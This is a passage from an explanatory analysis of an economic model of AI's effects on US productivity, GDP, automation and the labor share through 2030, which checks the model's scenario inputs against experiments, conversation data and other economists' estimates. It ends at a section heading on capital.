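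To check the estimates, researchers gave Claude the titles and descriptions of 1,000 software tasks for which developers had tracked their actual hours. The rank correlation between Claude's estimates and the actual times was 0.44, not far below the 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. This is encouraging, but it tests only the time needed without AI, and only for software. Claude's estimates of the time people spent with AI had no such check, and Claude could not see what people did after the conversation ended. Someone who gets a draft in five minutes and spends an hour correcting it has saved much less time than Claude would estimate from the transcript. People also tend to bring Claude the tasks it is good at, so the average is weak evidence about the tasks they don't bring.

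Conversation records are also likely to overstate the gain because they capture the mix of work people do with AI, which contains more of the tasks that AI speeds up most. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives the example of a worker who always divides her time equally between writing documents and writing code. Before AI, a document takes her one hour and a code change takes five. With AI, each takes one hour. In ten hours she used to produce five documents and one code change. The same work now takes six hours, so she is 67 percent more productive at it. But in ten hours with AI she produces five documents and five code changes, which would once have taken 30 hours, so on her new work she appears to be 200 percent more productive. The value of what she produces has risen by 124 percent. An average over conversation records is closer to the 200 percent figure.

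Experiments have generally found smaller savings. Tamkin and McCrory list randomized trials with time savings of 56, 40, 26 and 14 percent, and some in which AI slowed people down. In logs, the four savings are gains of 0.82, 0.51, 0.30 and 0.15. All the scenario values fall within this range. The extreme scenario's 0.80 for 2030 is roughly the best of these results applied to every task instance AI performs, and is half of the 1.6 from conversations. In the experiments behind *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, each year of progress in AI models cut the time a task took by 8 percent, which implies a yearly increase of about 0.08 log points. That is closer to the extreme scenario's 0.10 than to the substantial scenario's 0.028.

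The gain also fits poorly with the evidence for the affected mass. Eloundou and colleagues rate a task as feasible only if AI can at least double its speed, a gain of 0.69 log points. Only the extreme scenario reaches that level. In the other two, AI comes to affect more of these tasks by 2030 but lowers their cost by less than the speed-up that qualified them as feasible. Time spent checking and correcting AI's work could explain the shortfall, but then the ratings overstate what AI delivers in practice.

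A more serious problem is that nearly all this evidence concerns people working with AI, while in the substantial and extreme scenarios AI does most of its task instances without a worker. The model applies the same gain to both. But when AI works alone, no worker's time is used, so the gain should be measured by the cost of computing and other capital, not by time saved. If a lawyer's contract review costs $100, the extreme scenario's gain of 0.80 means that an automated review costs $45. Someone who expects AI to do it for $5 is assuming a gain of 3.0, almost four times as large. The scenarios may well understate the productivity gains from automation, at least for tasks whose results need little checking.

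### The automation share

The automation share is the fraction of AI-performed instances that AI does outright; in the rest, a worker does the task with AI's help. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90, using Appel and colleagues' classification of Claude conversations into five categories. Two count as automation, in which the user either hands over a task with little back-and-forth (directive use) or lets Claude do the task and reports back on how it went. The other three count as augmentation, in which the user is learning about a subject, working through a task with Claude, or asking for comments on finished work.

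In August 2025 automation made up 49 percent of conversations on Claude.ai and 77 percent of companies' traffic through the API, the interface for building Claude into their own software. Augmentation made up 12 percent of API traffic. The modest scenario's 0.50 corresponds to chat use in 2025, and the substantial scenario's 0.75 to API use. In the extreme scenario, at 0.90, people mostly leave AI agents to carry out whole pieces of work.

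These categories probably don't match the model's concept of automation, in which all the pay for an automated instance goes to capital. A lawyer who has Claude draft a memo in one exchange and then spends the afternoon rewriting it would probably be recorded as a directive user, even though she is still doing the task with AI's help. Some API traffic may be work that nobody would have paid a person to do, such as sorting millions of customer comments, so it displaces no one. For both reasons, the records probably overstate the automation share. They also count conversations, whereas the model weights tasks by pay, and it isn't clear whether that difference raises or lowers the share.

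The automation share stays constant throughout each scenario. In the extreme scenario, AI therefore does 90 percent of its task instances alone as early as mid-2026, a higher share than in either set of records. This has little effect, because AI does so few instances at that date. But the evidence points to a rising share. Directive use on Claude.ai rose from 27 percent of conversations in late 2024 to 39 percent in August 2025. The model's equations allow the share to rise, though none of the three scenarios uses this option. If the share in the extreme scenario rose to 90 percent by 2030 instead of starting there, the total amount of automation in 2030 would be the same, but more of it would happen in the last years, and unemployment in 2030 would probably be somewhat higher.

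### The reinstatement ratio

New technology also creates work. The reinstatement ratio is the number of new human tasks that appear for each task AI automates, with both weighted by pay. It is 0.50 in the modest scenario, 0.25 in the substantial one and zero in the extreme one.

The historical benchmark is a 2019 study by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who inferred automation and new tasks from changes in labor's share of income in different industries rather than counting tasks directly. According to Korinek and colleagues, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that the ratio of new tasks to automated ones was about 1 between 1947 and 1987 and about 0.5 between 1987 and 2017. The modest scenario, the mildest of the three, has the same ratio as the later, less favorable period. None of the scenarios has the earlier ratio, although the model would allow it.

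The short horizon is some reason to choose low values. Acemoglu and Restrepo's ratios describe periods of several decades, in which firms had time to invent new kinds of work and people had time to train for them. In the model, new tasks appear at the same time as the automation that creates them, and employers immediately fill them with cognitive workers. If new tasks lag behind automation by five or ten years, even a ratio of 0.50 is too high for the period to 2030. A constant ratio also rules out AI destroying tasks first and creating new ones later, in which case job losses would be worse by 2030 than in the long run.

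### Assumptions that rise together

From the modest scenario to the extreme one, AI becomes more capable and more widely used, does more of its work alone, and creates fewer new tasks for people. The model does not link these changes. The table shows their combined effect on the number of tasks left for people, calculated from the scenario values.

| At the start of 2030, percent of the economy's labor tasks | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
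|---|---|---|---|
| Done with AI | 4 | 12 | 30 |
| Done by AI alone | 2 | 9 | 27 |
| New tasks for people | 1 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Net loss of tasks for people | 1 | 6.8 | 27 |

AI does seven and a half times as much work in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, but the net loss of tasks for people is 27 times as large. If the extreme scenario used the modest scenario's automation share and reinstatement ratio, AI would still do 30 percent of all task instances, but only 15 percent without people. New tasks for people would offset 7.5 percent, leaving a net loss of 7.5 percent, barely more than in the substantial scenario. Nearly three quarters of the extreme scenario's displacement therefore comes from assuming that AI replaces workers more often and creates no new tasks. The rest comes from the amount of work AI does.

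The case for moving the assumptions together is that a more capable system needs less supervision, and that an AI able to do most existing cognitive tasks could probably do most new ones too. The growth of directive use fits this view, but Appel and colleagues point out that models may have become better at finishing tasks on their own, or users may have learned to delegate. In the second case, the workers who adapt best could see greater demand for their skills and higher wages.

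However, Appel and colleagues also found that in countries where Claude use is higher relative to the working-age population, a smaller share of that use is automation, even after adjusting for the kinds of tasks people bring to it. They can only speculate about why, and a comparison between countries at one moment is weak evidence about what will happen in one country over time. Still, the finding doesn't support the assumption that wider use goes with more automation. None of the three scenarios describes AI that is very capable and widely used but mainly assists people, so readers who expect that future have to enter it in the tool.

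## How cheaper tasks become higher GDP

In the substantial scenario, AI raises measured TFP by about 3 percent and GDP by 8.3 percent. The productivity gain is the product of four numbers in the model. The rest of the rise in GDP requires a much larger capital stock.

### How tasks combine into output

Korinek and colleagues treat the economy's output as a combination of all its task instances. They use a standard formula, the CES production function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"):

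Y = ( Σ ω_i^(1/σ) × y_i^((σ−1)/σ) )^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, y_i is the quantity of instance *i*, ω_i is that instance's share of total spending in 2024, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. At their value of σ = 0.5, the formula reduces to

Y = 1 / Σ (ω_i² / y_i).

Suppose an economy has only two tasks, paperwork and construction, and spends half its money on each. With 50 units of each, output is 100. Doubling the paperwork raises output to 133. Even unlimited paperwork raises it only to 200, because the amount of construction stays the same. If each task could perfectly replace the other, doubling the paperwork would raise output to 150, and adding more would raise it without limit.

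Economists call tasks with an elasticity below 1 complements, and the tasks that hold back the rest bottlenecks or weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) traces the idea to Michael Kremer's "O-ring" theory, named after the rubber seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. Jones gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

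In the substantial scenario, the cost of task instances done with AI falls by 36 percent. At an elasticity of 0.5, the economy then buys about 25 percent more of these instances, relative to others, and spends about 20 percent less on them.

Either a worker or capital can perform each instance of a task, and firms choose whichever costs less. A worker's cost per instance is the wage divided by the number of instances the worker completes, and capital's is its rental price divided by the number it completes. AI that assists raises the worker's output, while AI that automates makes capital productive enough to perform the instance more cheaply than a worker could.

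Firms could hand automated work back to people if capital became expensive enough relative to labor, but this doesn't happen in any of the scenarios. In the extreme scenario, capital costs about 16 percent more to rent in 2030 than it would without AI, and cognitive workers earn 11.5 percent less. These figures imply that AI's cost advantage on an automated instance shrinks from 55 percent to about 41 percent, which is still large.

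### From cheaper tasks to productivity

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten published a theorem that relates cheaper tasks to the productivity of the whole economy. To a first approximation, when a task becomes cheaper, productivity rises by the percentage fall in its cost multiplied by its share of total spending. If work that accounts for 5 percent of spending becomes 10 percent cheaper, the economy becomes 0.5 percent more productive. Workers and machines will also move between tasks as prices change, but for small changes this adds almost nothing, because in a competitive economy an additional worker is worth about the same everywhere.

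In the model, labor's tasks account for 60 percent of spending. With the affected mass *m*, the diffusion share *d* and the gain per instance *a*, the theorem therefore gives

rise in measured TFP ≈ 0.6 × m × d × a.

In the substantial scenario, this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3 percent. It is 0.007 in the modest scenario and 0.144 in the extreme one. The formula does not include the automation share because an instance that costs 36 percent less adds the same amount to productivity whether AI does it alone or helps a worker do it.

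The approximation overstates large gains. As a task gets cheaper, the economy spends a smaller share of its income on it, so further falls in its cost add less to GDP. The exact gain is 0.029 in the substantial scenario and 0.122 in the extreme one, the latter calculated from the paper's formula. Faster research adds a little more, bringing the gains to the 3.1 and 13.4 percent that Korinek and colleagues report.

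### From productivity to GDP

The automation share has a large effect on GDP. Suppose a lawyer charges $100 to review a contract, and AI takes over one review at a cost of $64, all of which pays for computers and other capital. The client still gets the review, and the lawyer now has time for other work worth $100, so GDP rises by $100. This increase consists of $64 for capital that the economy was not using before and $36 of higher productivity. If AI had helped the lawyer with the review instead, it would have freed $36 worth of her time, and GDP would have risen by $36.

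The paper's first-order equation for output per worker adds up such effects across the economy:

GDP gap ≈ mda + (1 − ρ)ψmd − (1 − σ)ψmda − σ × (0.4/0.6) × R

Here ψ is the automation share, ρ is the reinstatement ratio, and R is the rise in the rental price of capital, about 0.045 in the substantial scenario. The paper does not split the GDP results into these four parts, so the figures below are calculated from its equation.

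| Contribution to the GDP gap in 2030, log points | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost savings | 0.012 | 0.054 | 0.240 |
| Tasks moved from people to capital | 0.010 | 0.0675 | 0.270 |
| Lower spending on automated tasks | −0.003 | −0.020 | −0.108 |
| Dearer capital | −0.003 | −0.015 | −0.056 |
| Sum | 0.016 | 0.086 | 0.346 |
| GDP gap in the paper, in log points | 0.016 | 0.080 | 0.281 |

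In the substantial scenario, cost savings contribute 0.054. This is the productivity gain of 0.032 divided by 0.6, on the assumption that the capital stock grows in step with output. The largest contribution, 0.0675, comes from capital taking over tasks. It equals the net loss of tasks for people calculated earlier, which frees 6.75 percent of labor for other work.

Two effects reduce the total. Automated reviews cost less than the lawyers did, and demand for them rises only half as much as their price falls, so the economy uses less capital for them than the old wage bill would have bought. Capital also becomes more expensive as firms compete for it, so they use less of it.

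The sum of 0.086 corresponds to a rise of about 9 percent, somewhat more than the 8.3 percent in the paper, mainly because the equation assumes displaced workers find other work immediately, whereas the paper calculates GDP from the people who have jobs. The difference is small in the substantial scenario but large in the extreme scenario, where the equation gives a gap of 41 percent, compared with 32 percent in the paper.

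All of the rise in GDP beyond the productivity gain depends on additional capital. If the capital stock could not grow, its rental price would rise by about 0.21 log points in the substantial scenario, and the loss from more expensive capital would be 0.069 instead of 0.015. GDP would then rise by 0.032, exactly the productivity gain. In the paper's results, the capital stock is 13.8 percent larger than on the no-AI path. By the growth accounting described earlier, that extra capital contributes a little over 0.05 of the 0.080 gap in GDP, productivity contributes 0.03, and lower employment subtracts about 0.005.

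### How much investment this takes

The model's capital stock is worth about three and a half years of GDP, or roughly $117 trillion at the start of 2030 without AI. An extra 13.8 percent is about $16 trillion. The extreme scenario has 56.3 percent more capital, or about $66 trillion, which is twice annual US GDP. Investors would have to supply nearly all of it between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, at about $18 trillion a year, or around half of GDP over the period. Ordinary investment, which in the model covers 5 percent depreciation and 2 percent growth, would take up almost another quarter of GDP.

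These dollar figures, calculated from the paper's results, make the extreme scenario's GDP hard to believe unless foreign savers pay for much of the investment. The model allows for foreign finance but does not represent anyone's decision to save. Korinek and colleagues say that their elasticity of capital supply, 3, is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They defend it by arguing that much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which a world market finances and firms can build in a year or two. That argument is reasonable for the substantial scenario, in which the extra investment is about an eighth of GDP a year, but much less convincing for the extreme one.

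The authors also run both scenarios with other elasticities.

| GDP in 2030, percent above the no-AI path | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 3 (baseline) | Elasticity 6 | Unlimited capital at an unchanged price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 6.4 | 8.3 | 9.1 | 10.0 |
| Extreme | 21.3 | 32.4 | 37.2 | 43.3 |

Even with an elasticity of 1, the capital stock in the extreme scenario is 33.5 percent larger, which would take about $39 trillion of extra capital.

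### Why Acemoglu's estimate is so much smaller

Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024) used a closely related model, with the same elasticity of 0.5 and the same theorem, and concluded that AI would raise TFP by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. Acemoglu started from ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, which implied that AI could affect 20 percent of US labor tasks. A study of computer vision suggested that using AI would be profitable for 23 percent of such tasks within ten years. He put the savings at 27 percent of labor costs, the average of two experiments in which people wrote 40 percent faster with AI and customer service agents worked 14 percent faster. Labor accounts for 53.5 percent of costs in the affected industries.

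His calculation therefore has the same four factors as the formula above, and the inputs can be compared directly.

| | Acemoglu | Modest | Substantial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor's share of costs | 0.535 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Share of those done with AI | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Saving on each | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Product: rise in TFP | 0.0066 | 0.0072 | 0.0324 |

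His inputs are almost the same as the modest scenario's. The main difference is that he allowed ten years for a gain that the modest scenario reaches by the start of 2030. The substantial scenario's productivity gain is about five times his because the share of tasks, the use of AI and the saving per task are each between 1.5 and 1.75 times as large, and these factors multiply.

Different assumptions about capital growth widen the gap further. In his main estimate, Acemoglu assumed that capital grows only in proportion to the productivity gain, because generative AI did not seem to require huge investments by its users. Under that assumption, a 0.66 percent gain in TFP raises GDP by 1.16 percent. With a larger investment response, like the one to earlier automation, he got a GDP gain of at most 1.56 percent. In the substantial scenario, GDP rises by about 2.7 percent for every 1 percent gain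 in TFP, compared with 1.75 percent in his main estimate. The scenario's inputs give five times his productivity gain, and its capital response is about one and a half times as strong, so its GDP effect is about seven times as large.

Some of his inputs look too low for 2026. The experiments used AI models from 2023 or earlier, and the 23 percent is extrapolated from a different technology, which he admits is "not an innocuous step". But his distinction between easy and hard tasks counts against the larger scenarios. The experiments covered tasks, such as drafting a press release, that are easy for AI to learn because they have a clear measure of success. Diagnosing a patient or advising a client depends much more on context, and he assumed savings of only 7 percent on tasks like these, which lowers his estimate to 0.53 percent. In the substantial and extreme scenarios, by contrast, the average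 gain rises as AI spreads to more tasks. That could happen, but only if models improve fast enough to outweigh the added difficulty of the work.

Acemoglu also cautions that GDP can exaggerate how much better off people are. When extra investment makes GDP rise by more than TFP, people give up consumption to pay for that investment, so the additional GDP does not add to their welfare. By this reasoning, the benefit to Americans in the substantial scenario is closer to 3 percent than to 8.

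### How much the bottlenecks matter

The elasticity of substitution of 0.5 comes from an estimate by Anders Humlum that compared three broad groups of occupations. This is weak support for a value applied to every task in the economy, and Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that estimates range from below 1 to above 1. They also apply the value within a task, which makes a contract review by AI and one by a lawyer complements. This is odd because many clients would accept one in place of the other. If they did, they would switch to the cheaper AI reviews, and both the productivity gain and the loss of work for lawyers would be larger.

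Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use an elasticity between tasks of 0.3, lower than the scenarios' 0.5, which makes bottlenecks more severe. They start from estimates of how easily firms substitute capital for labor. When wages rise, firms buy less of the work that people do and give some of people's tasks to machines. The capital–labor elasticity reflects both responses, so it should be higher than the elasticity between tasks. One literature review puts the capital–labor elasticity at 0.3, while other recent studies find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. The review's figure would rule out the scenarios' 0.5, but the highest estimates would allow it.

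The other evidence is that the share of income going to computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, even though chips now hold 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Prices fell faster than use grew, as one would expect with an elasticity below 1, but this doesn't help much in choosing between 0.3 and 0.5.

The choice of elasticity matters little for GDP in 2030. Solving the paper's exact equations, with workers changing jobs instantly and new ideas left out, gives a GDP gap in the substantial scenario of 8.7 percent with an elasticity of 0.3, 8.9 percent with 0.5 and 9.5 percent with 1. In the extreme scenario, the gaps are 42, 43 and 50 percent. The supply of capital makes a much bigger difference. Stronger bottlenecks would probably do more damage than this calculation shows if displaced workers were slow to find other work.

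Bottlenecks matter less in the paper's scenarios than they would if tasks became almost free, because even the extreme scenario's AI makes tasks only 55 percent cheaper. Suppose the 12 percent of task instances that AI performs in the substantial scenario cost nothing. Hulten's approximation would give an infinite gain, but the paper's exact formula limits the rise in TFP to 16 percent with an elasticity of 0.5 and 11 percent with 0.3.

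Jones has used this kind of limit to argue that AI's effect on growth will be modest for some time. Conversable Economist reports two of his examples. Software is about 2 percent of the US economy, so even free and unlimited software would add only a little to GDP. If AI replaced all cognitive labor, which he takes to be half of the economy's inputs, GDP would rise by 19 percent. In the extreme scenario, which he co-wrote, GDP rises by 32 percent even though AI does less than half of cognitive work.

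The two results are compatible because they appear to rest on different assumptions. The CES formula gives a 19 percent increase in GDP if the output of half of all tasks becomes unlimited, the elasticity is about 0.2, and no additional workers or capital go into the other half. With an elasticity of 0.5, GDP would double under the same conditions. In the extreme scenario, however, many displaced workers move to other tasks and the capital stock grows by more than half.

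The speed of automation is a more important difference. Jones and Tonetti find that growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. In their model, how quickly firms automate depends on how fast machines improve, using estimates based on past data. The 2030 scenarios instead assume a pace, so the values chosen for *m* and *d* already reflect whether many of the obstacles that would slow automation are present.

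Jones and Tonetti also show that if a firm replaces a worker as soon as a machine costs the same, the switch adds nothing to productivity at first, and the gain comes later as the machine improves. Korinek and colleagues instead assume that every automated instance brings the full average gain immediately. This is reasonable if a new AI model suddenly makes many tasks much cheaper and firms take years to adopt it. But if firms adopt AI as soon as it breaks even, the extreme scenario's gain of 0.80 is too high for 2030, because by then AI will have been doing most of the automated tasks for less than two years.

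## How the gains are divided between workers and owners of capital

In the substantial scenario, GDP is 8.3 percent above the no-AI path and capital income is 18.9 percent above, but total labor income is only 1.4 percent above. Average pay equals output per worker multiplied by labor's share of output. In logs, the gap in wages relative to the no-AI path is therefore the gap in output per worker plus the change in the labor share. The equation behind the GDP results gave a gap of 0.086 in output per worker, and the log of the labor share falls by about 0.062, which leaves a little over 0.02 for wages.

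### Why the labor share falls

Korinek and colleagues write the change in the labor share, to a first approximation, as the sum of three effects:

change in ln(labor share) ≈ −(1 − ρ)ψmd + (1 − σ)ψmda − (1 − σ) × (0.4/0.6) × R

The symbols are the same as in the GDP equation.

When AI takes over a contract review that a lawyer used to do for $100, everything the client now pays goes to capital, whether the automated review costs $64 or $99. In the substantial scenario, AI automates 9 percent of labor tasks, and new human tasks replace a quarter of these, so labor loses 6.75 percent of its income and the first term is −0.0675.

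Part of that comes back because the tasks people still do become expensive relative to the automated ones. When the price of a review falls from $100 to $64, clients spend about 20 percent less on reviews and spend that money instead on work that people still do and that buyers can't easily replace. This adds 0.5 × 0.09 × 0.45, or 0.020.

The last effect comes from capital's rental price, which rises by about 0.045 log points. Work done by machines then costs more. Buyers again cut back by less than the price rises, so a larger share of spending goes to capital. This subtracts 0.5 × 0.667 × 0.045, or 0.015.

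The total is −0.062, which takes the labor share from 60 percent to 56.4. The paper's exact formula gives 56.1. The table below applies the same formula to the paper's inputs and results to break down each scenario's fall in the labor share, in percentage points of national income. Rounding affects some of the sums.

| Change in the labor share by 2030, percentage points | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
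|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for tasks that AI takes over | −1.2 | −5.4 | −16.2 |
| Pay for new human tasks | +0.6 | +1.4 | 0 |
| Lower spending on automated tasks | +0.2 | +1.1 | +5.3 |
| Dearer capital | −0.2 | −0.9 | −3.9 |
| Total | −0.6 | −3.9 | −14.8 |

AI that only assists workers has almost no effect on the labor share, because workers keep the pay for the tasks it helps with. If AI assisted workers on the same 12 percent of task instances as in the substantial scenario, with the same gain on each, but automated none of them, the labor share would be 59.7 percent in 2030 by the paper's formulas. The average wage would be about 4 percent above the no-AI path instead of 2, even though GDP would rise by less than 5 percent instead of more than 8. A higher automation share therefore raises GDP but lowers wages.

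### How easily the economy can add capital

On the no-AI path, equipment worth $1,000 rents for $115 a year. Of this, $50 covers wear and tear and $65 is the owner's net return of 6.5 percent. The paper's supply schedule for capital says how much more equipment investors provide when that rent goes up:

gap in ln(capital stock) = ε × gap in ln(rental price)

In the substantial scenario, firms would want about 0.17 log points more capital if the rental price stayed the same. Roughly 0.05 of this comes from a more productive economy using more capital of every kind, and 0.12 from the tasks AI has taken over. For each 1 percent rise in the rental price, investors supply 3 percent more capital and firms want 0.83 percent less. Supply and demand therefore meet when the price has risen by 0.17/3.83, or 0.045 log points. Owners then earn a net return of about 7 percent, compared with 8.3 percent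 in the extreme scenario.

The schedule takes its form from a 2022 paper by Benjamin Moll, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo, in which households hold more wealth in the long run when the return is higher. In that paper, one extra percentage point of return raises the capital stock by 0.50 log points, which corresponds to an ε of about 6. Korinek and colleagues halve this to 3 because much of the evidence points to a less elastic supply, as Moll and his co-authors acknowledge, and because the economy in the 2022 paper takes decades to reach its long-run position. The argument described earlier, that a world market can finance computing equipment and firms can build it quickly, supports a higher value. Together, these considerations suggest a value below 6 and above what a few years of ordinary saving would provide, but 3 is only one of the values in that range.

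The choice has a much larger effect on wages than on GDP. The next table gives the paper's results for other elasticities.

| In 2030 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 (baseline) | ε = 6 | Unlimited capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial: average wage, percent gap from the no-AI path | −1.6 | +2.1 | +3.7 | +5.6 |
| Substantial: labor share, percent | 55.1 | 56.1 | 56.5 | 57.0 |
| Substantial: net return to capital, percent | 7.6 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 6.5 |
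| Extreme: average wage, percent gap from the no-AI path | −9.2 | +9.7 | +18.3 | +30.1 |
| Extreme: labor share, percent | 41.2 | 45.2 | 46.9 | 49.1 |
| Extreme: net return to capital, percent | 10.3 | 8.3 | 7.5 | 6.5 |

Anthropic says in the tool that average wages rise in all three scenarios. That is true with an elasticity of 3, but with an elasticity of 1 the average wage is below the no-AI path in two of the three, and in the extreme scenario it is also lower than in mid-2026. An elasticity of 1 is not outlandish over three and a half years, especially given how much investment the extreme scenario already requires at 3. Anthropic does not mention in the tool that the result depends on the elasticity.

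With unlimited capital, investors keep supplying equipment until the return is back at 6.5 percent. The labor share in the extreme scenario still falls by 11 points, but the average wage is 30 percent higher. Owners receive more income only because they own more capital, and the entire productivity gain goes to workers. Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning showed in 2019 that technical change can't lower the average wage under these conditions. Economists often assume these conditions hold in the long run, and Korinek and colleagues agree that wages typically rise in the end. Their less favorable results for 2030 cover the years before capital catches up. Anthropic credits several economists who read a draft with pointing out that AI may raise the return to capital, and the model now includes this effect.

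### When the average wage falls

Firms pay out all their income as wages or as rent on capital, so the two prices together must absorb the whole productivity gain:

0.6 × wage gap + 0.4 × rental price gap ≈ 0.6 × mda

Each 1 percent rise in the rental price therefore lowers the wage by two thirds of a percent. In the substantial scenario, *mda* is 0.054, so the wage falls if the rental price rises by more than one and a half times that, or 0.081. The rental price rises by 0.045 with an elasticity of 3, so the wage rises, but by about 0.09 with an elasticity of 1, so the wage falls.

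The paper also gives a formula for the elasticity at which the wage gap is zero. For the substantial scenario, the formula gives about 1.3, but it is a first-order approximation and becomes unreliable for large changes. Interpolating between the exact results in the table gives roughly 1.5 in the substantial scenario and 1.7 in the extreme one. If Korinek and colleagues had used a quarter of Moll, Rachel and Restrepo's value instead of half, the average wage would have been about level with the no-AI path in the substantial scenario and slightly below it in the extreme one.

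The break-even point also depends on how much AI saves on the tasks it takes over. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so automation" for technology that replaces workers but is only slightly cheaper than they are, such as self-checkout machines. This kind of technology shifts a task's whole wage bill to capital, which creates a large demand for equipment but adds little output to pay for it. Capital then becomes expensive, which lowers wages.

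Suppose everything in the substantial scenario stayed the same except that AI lowered the cost of a task by 0.10 log points instead of 0.45, so that the automated contract review cost about $90. According to the paper's formulas, with workers changing jobs instantly, GDP would still be about 6 percent above the no-AI path, mostly because of the additional capital. The average wage would be about 2 percent below that path. The elasticity of capital supply would have to be around 9 to keep wages from falling.

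For a given number of automated tasks, people as a group are better off if the AI that replaces them is much cheaper than they were, contrary to a common intuition about which AI is worse for workers. The smallest gain in any of the scenarios is 0.30, so none of them describes so-so automation, although some of the experiments discussed earlier found gains half that size. Korinek and colleagues note that values within the ranges they consider can produce losses of labor income that are large relative to the gain in GDP.

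### Why labor income stands still in the extreme scenario

In the extreme scenario, the economy is 32 percent larger than it would have been without AI, but labor's share of it is about 45 percent instead of about 60 percent. Workers collectively earn about as much as they would have without AI, a result that Brown also reported. Their income is about $20 trillion in both cases, out of a total of $44.4 trillion with AI and $33.6 trillion without it.

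The average wage is nevertheless 9.7 percent higher, because it counts only people who have jobs. Unemployment is 11.9 percent instead of 3.8, so about 8 percent fewer people are working, which leaves total wages almost unchanged. Among those still employed, pay falls in cognitive occupations and rises in all others. For someone about to enter the labor force who doesn't know what kind of job she will find, or whether she will find one, total wages are a better guide to her prospects than the average wage.

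The near-perfect match between labor income and its no-AI level is a coincidence of the chosen elasticity. Multiplying the paper's labor shares by its GDP figures puts labor income 17 percent below the no-AI path with an elasticity of 1, 7 percent above it with an elasticity of 6, and 17 percent above it with unlimited capital. The finding that labor income stagnates is therefore less robust than the finding that the labor share falls, which holds at every elasticity in the table.

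Capital income rises by 81 percent. There is 56 percent more capital, and each unit of it rents for 16 percent more. But the 81 percent is a gross figure that includes the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, and people have to save or borrow to pay for the new capital in the first place. Calculated from the paper's results, the roughly $11 trillion a year of additional capital income consists of the following parts:

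| Use of the additional capital income in the extreme scenario, 2030 | Trillions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Replacing wear and tear on the additional capital | 3.3 |
| Net return to investors who financed the additional capital | 5.5 |
| Higher return on capital that would exist without AI | 2.2 |

Only the $2.2 trillion is a windfall, meaning its recipients did not have to invest anything extra. The $5.5 trillion goes to whoever pays for the new data centers and equipment. If foreigners finance some of the new capital, their return on it counts toward US GDP but is not income for Americans. The model leaves out who owns capital, which could be foreign investors, a few wealthy families or workers' own pension funds, so its capital share doesn't measure the share of income going to the rich.

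### How fast the share falls compared with the past

Korinek and colleagues compare the substantial scenario with the four decades after 1980, when the labor share fell by slightly more. Their figure for those decades comes from a 2014 study by Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, which is too old to cover the last of them. The best-known official series shows a larger decline of about seven points, from an average of 62.4 percent in the 1980s to 55.5 percent since the start of 2020 (Scheid 2026). In the substantial scenario, the share falls by a little more than half that much in three and a half years, which is still several times the historical speed. In the extreme scenario, it falls by 14.8 points, about twice the historical decline.

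The official labor share has also been falling quickly. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* series, it fell 1.6 percent, or a little under one percentage point, in the year to the third quarter of 2026. That is not far from the substantial scenario's average decline of 1.1 points a year. Scheid attributes the low share at least partly to the adoption of AI. The model gives little support for a large role for AI so far. With the substantial scenario's inputs for mid-2026, its formulas put the labor share only about half a point below where it would be without AI. GDN Online lists older causes of the long decline, including weaker unions and globalization.

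Inflation explains much of the most recent drop in labor's share. In the second quarter of 2026, hourly pay in the business sector rose at an annual rate of 2.4 percent and output per hour at 1.2 percent, while the prices businesses received rose at 7.4 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Pay fell relative to the value of what workers produced, at an annual rate of about 6 percent, or 1.5 percent in the quarter. That is enough to account for the fall from 53.7 to 52.9 percent in the first estimates that GDN Online reported. The model does not include this kind of fall because it measures everything after inflation.

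### Why the model starts at 60 percent

The 53 percent that Brown compared with the model's results is the revised official figure for that quarter, 52.8 percent, rounded up. It is the lowest since the series began in 1947. The substantial scenario's 56 percent for 2030 measures something different, so the lower official figure doesn't mean that the economy had already fallen below that scenario's level.

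The official labor share series covers only nonfarm businesses, which produced about 76 percent of GDP in 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves out government and nonprofit institutions, which lowers the labor share because most of their measured output is pay. It also leaves out the value of living in owner-occupied homes, which raises the share because that value is nearly all capital income. Self-employed people's earnings mix pay for work with a return on what they own, so the Bureau assumes their hourly pay for work is the same as that of employees in their sector. The official measure of output also includes sales taxes, which go to neither workers nor owners, while the model has no such taxes.

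Another official measure is lower still. Pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 could become the first year since 1929 in which they are less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). This measure covers the whole economy but includes only employees' compensation, so none of what the self-employed earn counts as pay.

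The conventional 60 percent is closer to the official series' level in the 1980s than to its level in 2026, so differences in definition probably don't explain the whole gap. The starting point has little effect on the size of the fall. If the substantial scenario started from 53 percent, the paper's formulas would put the labor share at about 49 percent in 2030, a fall of 3.6 points instead of 3.9, and the average wage would rise about half a point less. The scenarios' falls are therefore more informative than their levels, and the 56 and 45 percent figures aren't directly comparable with published statistics.

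### What the model leaves out about capital

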